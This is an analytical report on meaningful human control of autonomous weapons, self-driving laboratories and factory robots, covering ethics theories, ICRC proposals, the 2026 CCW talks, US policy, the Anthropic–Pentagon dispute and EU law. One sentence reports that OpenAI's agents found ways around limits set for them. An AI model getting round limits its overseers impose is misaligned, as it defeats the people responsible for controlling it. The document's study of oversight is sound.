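A system can fail this test and still give correct answers. One program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies accurately, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon that recognises enemy trucks by the desert behind them would have the same fault, and tests in the desert would not reveal it.

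Tracing requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses buses with trucks, but think only the commander is responsible for how it is used. The commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon's abilities. No one meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone was honest.

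This account doesn't require anyone to be near the machine or to approve each action, since the relevant reasons may belong to a designer or a legislator. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it, which is why she is guilty.

That result depends on what counts as a reason. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds that "reasons" in the current debate can mean either the aims people actually have or the considerations that ought to guide them. If a weapon does exactly what a ruthless commander wants, it tracks her aims but not the reasons she ought to have.

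### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) says the basic problem with autonomous weapons is that the user doesn't know the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. It therefore proposes restricting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and requiring human supervision. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably.

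*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes three kinds of limits. An army can restrict the weapon, for instance by making it switch off after an hour. It can control the surroundings, by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out. It can also have somebody supervise the weapon and intervene if necessary. Together, these measures must give the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack.

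Armies have long combined several ways of keeping weapons under human control. Many robotic sentry guns find targets by themselves but leave the decision to fire to a person. Systems that protect vehicles from missiles fire automatically, but the crew can switch them off. Nobody can supervise a buried landmine, so armies have relied on fences and warning signs to keep civilians away. These didn't protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines.

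### From theory to design

An engineer can follow a limit of one hour or five square kilometres, but "respond to the relevant moral reasons" is much harder to build. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make tracking more specific for cars that switch between human and automated driving. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues went further in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development* (2022), which proposes four properties for AI systems in general:

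1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it may operate.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
3. A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility.

In a self-driving laboratory, the first property could be a list of permitted chemicals and temperatures. The second would fail if the chemist wanted a new compound but the software checked only for a matching X-ray pattern, which is roughly what went wrong at A-Lab. The third guards against Elish's "moral crumple zones". The fourth would require the laboratory's records to name the person who set each limit.

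### The same six cases

The table applies all three approaches to six cases. Most of the verdicts are inferences, since none of these works assesses all six. The loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area looking for rocket launchers and dives at one when it finds it. The robot cell is a fenced area in a factory, with a stop button outside the fence.

| Case | Tracking and tracing | Limits and supervision | Design properties |
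|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Fails if the army wants to hit only soldiers, because the mine responds to weight | Fails: it can stay active for years without supervision | Fails: nobody can control it once it is buried |
| Ship's missile defence | Passes if it can tell missiles from aircraft and the captain knows its limits | Passes: few types of target, short use, and a crew that can switch it off | Passes if blame falls on whoever chose to switch it on, not on a sailor with no time to react |
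| Loitering munition | Depends on whether it would hold off if civilians were near the launcher | Depends on the area, the duration and the radio link | Depends on whether the operator can still call it off |
| 20-second approval of a target chosen by software | Fails: the officer would rarely find out that the target was a civilian | Mostly outside its scope, because a person formally approves the target | Fails: the officer answers for more than she can check |
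| Self-driving laboratory with a fixed list of chemicals | Passes if the list rules out dangerous mixtures and the chemist understands the software | Passes, if the limits also cover amounts and temperatures | Passes if the chemist can check what the laboratory claims to have made |
| Robot cell with a stop button | Passes if the fence keeps people out and an engineer understands the robot | Passes if the fence and the button both work | Fails if managers punish workers for pressing the button |

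The approaches differ most clearly on the 20-second approval. The ICRC's limits apply to weapons that select their own targets, so an army could avoid them by having an officer approve each target as a formality. That approval would not count as meaningful control under either tracking or the design properties. The commander who set the pace may satisfy tracing if she knew how often the software was wrong, but the system would still fail tracking because it wouldn't respond to evidence that a target was a civilian.

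The verdict on the landmine changes if the army that laid it doesn't care whom it kills. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reasoning about deliberate unlawful attacks, the mine then tracks the army's reasons and is under its control. The ICRC's approach still rules out the mine, because its limits are meant to protect the people who might step on it. Tracking and tracing help a court find out who is to blame, but a treaty that banned only uncontrolled weapons would not ban this mine.

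The ship's missile defence is compatible with all three approaches, but it is harder to reconcile with the earlier demand for control over individual attacks. If the gun fires at four missiles in a minute, it meets Article 36's condition only if firing at all four counts as one attack. Writers such as Peter Asaro, who insist on a human decision shortly before each attack, would find the gun harder to accept.

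As a warning, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that a British Goalkeeper gun in the 1982 Falklands war classified an incoming Argentine missile as friendly because allies used the same type. The example is doubtful, since the Royal Navy acquired the Goalkeeper only after that war, but a system could make this kind of error if it identified a missile's type without identifying whose it was.

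The approaches give different results for the robot cell because only the design properties explicitly cover authority. Even if a button works perfectly, a worker might not press it if she would lose her bonus for doing so.

### Is the phrase too vague?

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof complains of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that it could become an "empty platitude" that would only appear to settle the problem.

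Supporters reply that the vagueness was deliberate. Article 36 (2016) says it always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate, and Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" as a sign that people still have to agree on the details. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that helps dialogue, though they too think someone must eventually specify what it means.

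The reply is convincing for the start of a negotiation, because governments that disagree about a ban can still discuss what kind of control they want. But vagueness is a serious fault in a final rule. Two governments could both promise meaningful control when one means that an officer approves every target and the other means only that an officer chose the search area days earlier, and an engineer would not know which meaning to build for.

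### Control spread over many people

Ekelhof also argues that the debate often pictures one person deciding whether to fire, whereas military control is spread across many people and stages. In a planned air strike, intelligence staff propose the target, lawyers and commanders review it, and planners choose the weapon. The pilot may then drop a bomb on coordinates she had no part in choosing. She has little control over what it hits, although the organisation may have a great deal. The pilot could therefore be less of a safeguard than she seems, and removing her could change less than expected.

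Horowitz and Scharre describe the same division of work and conclude that each person can answer for her own part. This works only if the parts add up to a full check. At Minab, several people each had some control, but nobody combined what each of them knew. Several people can therefore share control and it can still be meaningful, provided the organisation can show who checks the target's identity, who checks that the information is current and who can cancel the attack.

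Roff and Moyes would say that earlier control can't replace judgement about the particular attack. They are right where conditions change quickly, because a lawyer who reviewed a target on Monday doesn't know who is standing beside it on Thursday. The earlier review may be enough for a fixed military radar on an empty island.

### Oversight that excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, as the research on weak reviewers also suggests. He also found that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use.

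Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both before the agency could go ahead.

The better definitions of *meaningful* control exclude the nominal oversight that Green criticises, but an organisation can adopt the phrase without the tests. His proposal could be slow. Armies can't publish their targeting software for debate, so a closed committee or an independent inspector should review it instead. His study covers civilian government, so it doesn't show how often armed forces make the same mistake. But the 20-second approval closely fits his description, because the officer's signature makes the list look checked.

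### Control without approving every action

If approving each action is often a formality, an organisation can instead have people set limits on the system beforehand, monitor it as it runs, check a sample of its decisions and halt it when something goes wrong. These measures work best together, and each has its own requirements.

Limits work by reducing how many chances a machine has to make a harmful mistake. For the loitering munition, the expected number of civilian vehicles it will mistake for a launcher is

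M = v × A × t × m

where *v* is the number of civilian vehicles that pass through each square kilometre in an hour, *A* is the search area, *t* is the time in hours and *m* is the chance of mistaking any one of them. Suppose *v* is 0.5 and *m* is 1 percent. A drone that searches 10 square kilometres for two hours will meet about ten civilian vehicles, and has about a 10 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a launcher. If the commander limits it to 2 square kilometres and half an hour, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

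The limits work only if the commander knows roughly how much traffic there is and how often the software errs, and if conditions stay as she expected. If a column of refugees raises the traffic fiftyfold, even the tighter limits leave a 22 percent chance of a mistake. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment, which closely match *t*, *A* and *m*. These criteria omit the number of civilians nearby, which is the factor most likely to change after launch.

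Something outside the machine must also enforce its limits. Separate laboratory software did this for the AI agent that screened oxidants. OpenAI's agents found ways around the limits set for them.

Monitoring needs a signal that changes when something is going wrong, and somebody who will notice it in time. In a reactor, a falling temperature can trigger an alarm, so nobody has to watch the gauge, but no gauge can show that a man is a civilian. People are poor at watching for rare faults, so monitoring works better when software raises the alarm and a person investigates. That person needs information from outside the system, or she will see only the system's existing assessment.

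Sampling means checking some decisions thoroughly instead of all of them briefly. The chance of finding at least one error among *n* randomly chosen decisions is

P = 1 − (1 − ec)^n

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *c* is the chance that the checker recognises a wrong one. If 1 percent are wrong and the checker always recognises them, she needs to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one. If she recognises only 40 percent of them, she needs about 750. Time spent on a careful check can therefore be worth more than a larger sample.

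The organisation must also tolerate the errors made before someone checking the sample finds a problem. Suppose a self-driving laboratory runs ten experiments an hour, a chemist checks one in 40, and a fault makes 10 percent of the results wrong. On average, she will find the first wrong result after 400 experiments, or 40 hours. The laboratory can throw away those results or repeat the experiments. An army can't undo 400 strikes, so it should check its sample before the attacks, by testing the software on past cases and holding back the whole target list if it finds too many errors.

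To halt a system safely, somebody must have the authority to press the stop button without fear of punishment, the command must reach the machine, and stopping must leave it in a safe state. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, and a chemical reaction can go on heating up after the robots have stopped. Designers therefore have to decide what each system should do when it is stopped. The arm might lower its load first, and the laboratory might keep the cooling on. A loitering munition that loses its radio link can't receive a command to stop, so it has to abandon the attack by default, even if that sometimes means losing a real target.

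## What current rules say about human control

No treaty requires a loitering munition to abandon its attack when it loses contact with its operator. It is subject to the laws of war like any other weapon, so whoever launches it must distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Governments have spent twelve years discussing whether autonomous weapons also need their own rules, and haven't agreed on any. European law on factory machines is much more specific. Laboratories have many safety rules, but hardly any about who or what chooses the experiments.

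### A draft with two tiers

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) describes a two-tier approach in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing international law and regulate the others.

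The main safeguard was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The first two words let the amount of control vary. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea might need no approval for each shot, while a drone that searches a town would need much tighter limits. One paragraph of the draft listed what control should include, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

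- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether the attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The third item would bar the drone swarm whose target tank formation has scattered from switching to single tanks elsewhere on its own, because that would change its mission. But nothing in the list requires a person to approve each target. The draft also didn't include a ban on weapons that target people, which Human Rights Watch wanted to add. Like the ICRC's proposed limits, the draft probably didn't cover cases where a person takes 20 seconds to approve a target that software chose.

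In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it should be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Diplomats said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the adopted version heavily watered down (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots also favour a treaty, but in a joint appeal they still considered this version a good enough basis for negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

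### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia was holding up proceedings over the rights of observers as the conference opened. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to finish within one year.

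The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it is only 28 percent. In practice a few governments did most of the objecting. Løvold describes how the wording changed:

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
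| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The conference ended on November 21, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The experts have two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

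Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. The United States prefers something closer to guidelines, and a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that its position had hardened over the previous six months. India and Turkey support this view, and Khaama Press reports that Israel also opposed the proposed approach. Existing law does already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. But the general duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how long a drone may search for a target, so two armies could in good faith set very different limits.

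Around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. Some of them argue that the laws of war bind states and people but not machines, which may leave nobody accountable for an attack. Campaigners add that armies will find it harder to give up these weapons once they depend on them. A News reports that the ICRC, which wants its proposed bans and restrictions to become binding law, regretted the outcome and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations.

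Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Løvold thinks it simply gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the members had never before agreed to draft anything on autonomous weapons beyond elements and principles, but they left open what the new document will require and whether it will be binding. The CCW's record is not encouraging, since it last restricted a new type of weapon in 1995, when it banned blinding lasers.

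Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could adopt strict rules without Russian or American consent, but the rules wouldn't bind either country. Members could also leave, as several European countries have left the mine ban because they fear Russia. Their withdrawal suggests that a treaty may lose members when its limits matter most.

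### American policy on autonomous weapons

American policy comes closer to covering the lost loitering munition. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If an autonomous weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

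Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them. The Pentagon has disclosed little about these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system. Its term "appropriate" is flexible, much like "context-appropriate" in the Geneva draft. Judgment can also be weaker than control, since a commander may exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that nobody can call back.

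The targeting doctrine of April 2026 covers how staff pick targets. It envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them, and NDTV's Bloomberg report quotes its warning that faster wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for following the law, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. The passage on full autonomy is in a chapter about the future, so it's better evidence of where planners think targeting is going than of what an officer may do today.

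On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. But it doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment, and it mentions human oversight only to accuse rival countries of neglecting it.

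A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. In his letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He feared that a rewrite in 90 days would weaken these safeguards, and that an adversary might even trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, leading the ally to close its bases to American forces. The privacy group EPIC objected more broadly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties.

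As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of the updated directive. A December 2 report by Vincent about the planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention an update. The 2023 version appears to remain in force, although the Pentagon could have issued a new one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

Congress could make the standard harder to change by writing it into law. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

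### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how a military uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and provided its model Claude for classified networks. In January 2026 Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After negotiations failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

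Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. It sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The Pentagon argued that the label was a lawful national security decision and that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, for example if a model shut down during one.

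The two designations went to different courts:

1. In March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the wider government ban. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, although it expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Defence contractors could then use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon.
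2. In August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after labelling it a risk, which didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.
3. The Pentagon replied that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). That was true at least under the second law, which Lin's ruling didn't cover.
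4. On September 25 the Washington court upheld that second designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to review the decision. No later ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so one designation was unlawful and the other remained in force.

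The two courts decided whether the government may blacklist a supplier that insists on its own standard for human control of weapons. Neither ruled on how much control a weapon needs. The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on software that might refuse a task during an operation, but it could choose another supplier without calling Anthropic a security threat. Anthropic's limits would protect people only while the Pentagon could not get an equally capable model from a company with fewer objections.

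The memorandum of June 5 also reduces suppliers' influence by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on. A limit in a commercial contract is therefore a weak substitute for a public rule, since the customer can refuse to accept it or buy elsewhere.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area in which rival powers have publicly agreed to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

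The 2022 wording is broader because it would also cover an officer like Petrov, whose judgement about a warning informed his leaders' decision. The American and Chinese leaders' promise mentioned only the decision itself, so a president could act on an AI system's mistaken warning without breaking that promise.

None of these commitments is a treaty, and no inspector checks whether governments keep them. They are still believable, because a leader has little to gain from giving AI the power to launch. A government might gain more from using AI for faster warnings and advice, where the promises are vaguer and a breach would be harder to notice.

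### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 applies only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk. Suppose a warehouse company uses software that watches how its staff work and assigns their tasks accordingly. The act lists this as a high-risk use, so Article 14 works as follows:

1. The software's developer (the "provider") must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
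2. The amount of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer builds some measures into the software where that is technically feasible, and identifies others for the warehouse company to carry out.
3. The overseer must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
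4. She must be able to ignore, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar.
5. Under a separate article, the warehouse company has to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support her.

When software identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

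Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so the overseer can be on the loop. Its requirements focus much more on what she must be able to do than on how well she does it. The article sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to test how many errors she catches, so an organisation could meet the requirements on paper and still give her only 20 seconds per case. Skitka's training experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard.

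These duties were due to apply to listed uses such as the warehouse software from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. It has postponed the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, to August 2, 2028. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

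The act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Maven without following Article 14. If a company sold the same software to a civilian police force, the act would apply to that use. The act also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 doesn't qualify for that exclusion, but using one to choose the next chemical mixture isn't on the act's list of high-risk uses.

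Most production decisions are also outside Article 14. An inspection camera that scraps good parts wastes money, but it doesn't usually endanger anyone's safety or rights. The learning controller at the Japanese chemical plant would probably be outside Article 14 too if it ran in Europe, because separate alarms and safety systems protect the column.

### Factory machines from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from January 20, 2027. It covers the physical safety of machines sold in the EU, including some that change their behaviour as they learn. These learning machines must not act beyond the task and space their manufacturer defined. The packing robot that broke a technician's arm would have violated this rule if it had learned to swing outside its defined space.

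Most machines also need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. When software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about safety decisions, and the records must be available for a year. If that software learns, an outside body must assess the machine before the manufacturer can sell it. Manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves.

For autonomous mobile machines, such as robots that carry pallets, the EU requires that a supervisor be able to receive alerts and remotely stop the machines or move them to a safe position. The machines must not run unless this supervisory function is active. This rules out full autonomy for them, even on a floor without workers.

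The regulation doesn't stop a company from building a lights-out factory. A robot behind a fence meets the safety requirements more easily if nobody goes inside, and the company can still let software decide what the factory makes and when. The rules require a stop button but have little effect on workers' authority to stop production.

### Laboratories without a rule of their own

No major country appears to have a law written specifically for self-driving laboratories, so ordinary workplace and chemical rules apply. In the United States, a laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals generally needs a written safety plan and a person responsible for it. Institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic experiments need approval from a biosafety committee. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, but a robot sold as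 a standard product wouldn't qualify for that exclusion.

These rules assume that people describe an experiment before it starts. A committee can approve a list of organisms and procedures, but software may then choose among thousands of combinations that no member considered. The approval is still adequate if the software is restricted to the list and every combination the list allows is safe.

Much of the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences depends on voluntary guidance or on conditions attached to public funding. A remote-controlled laboratory might therefore use a supplier that screens less carefully.

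### The three fields compared

| | Laboratories | Factories | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | General chemical, biological and workplace safety rules | EU Machinery Regulation, and the AI Act for some uses | Laws of war and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 |
| Must a person approve each action? | Usually not, but some experiments need approval beforehand | No | No general rule for autonomous weapons |
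| Must a person be able to stop the machine? | Depends on the equipment and local rules | Usually yes | American policy limits time and area, but no treaty requires a way to stop the weapon |
| Who checks? | Safety officers, committees and inspectors | Manufacturers, outside assessors and inspectors | Mostly the armed forces themselves |
| What comes next? | No dedicated law is scheduled | Machinery rules in January 2027, AI Act duties in December 2027 and August 2028 | A CCW text by late 2028, binding or not |

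The same robot arm could therefore fall under three sets of rules. If a European factory buys a new one with safety software that learns, the arm will need an outside assessment and an emergency stop. If a university builds the arm specially for a short experiment, the Machinery Regulation doesn't apply, though the university must still protect its staff. If an army mounts a gun on it, neither European law applies, and the army's own lawyers and engineers decide how much human control is enough.
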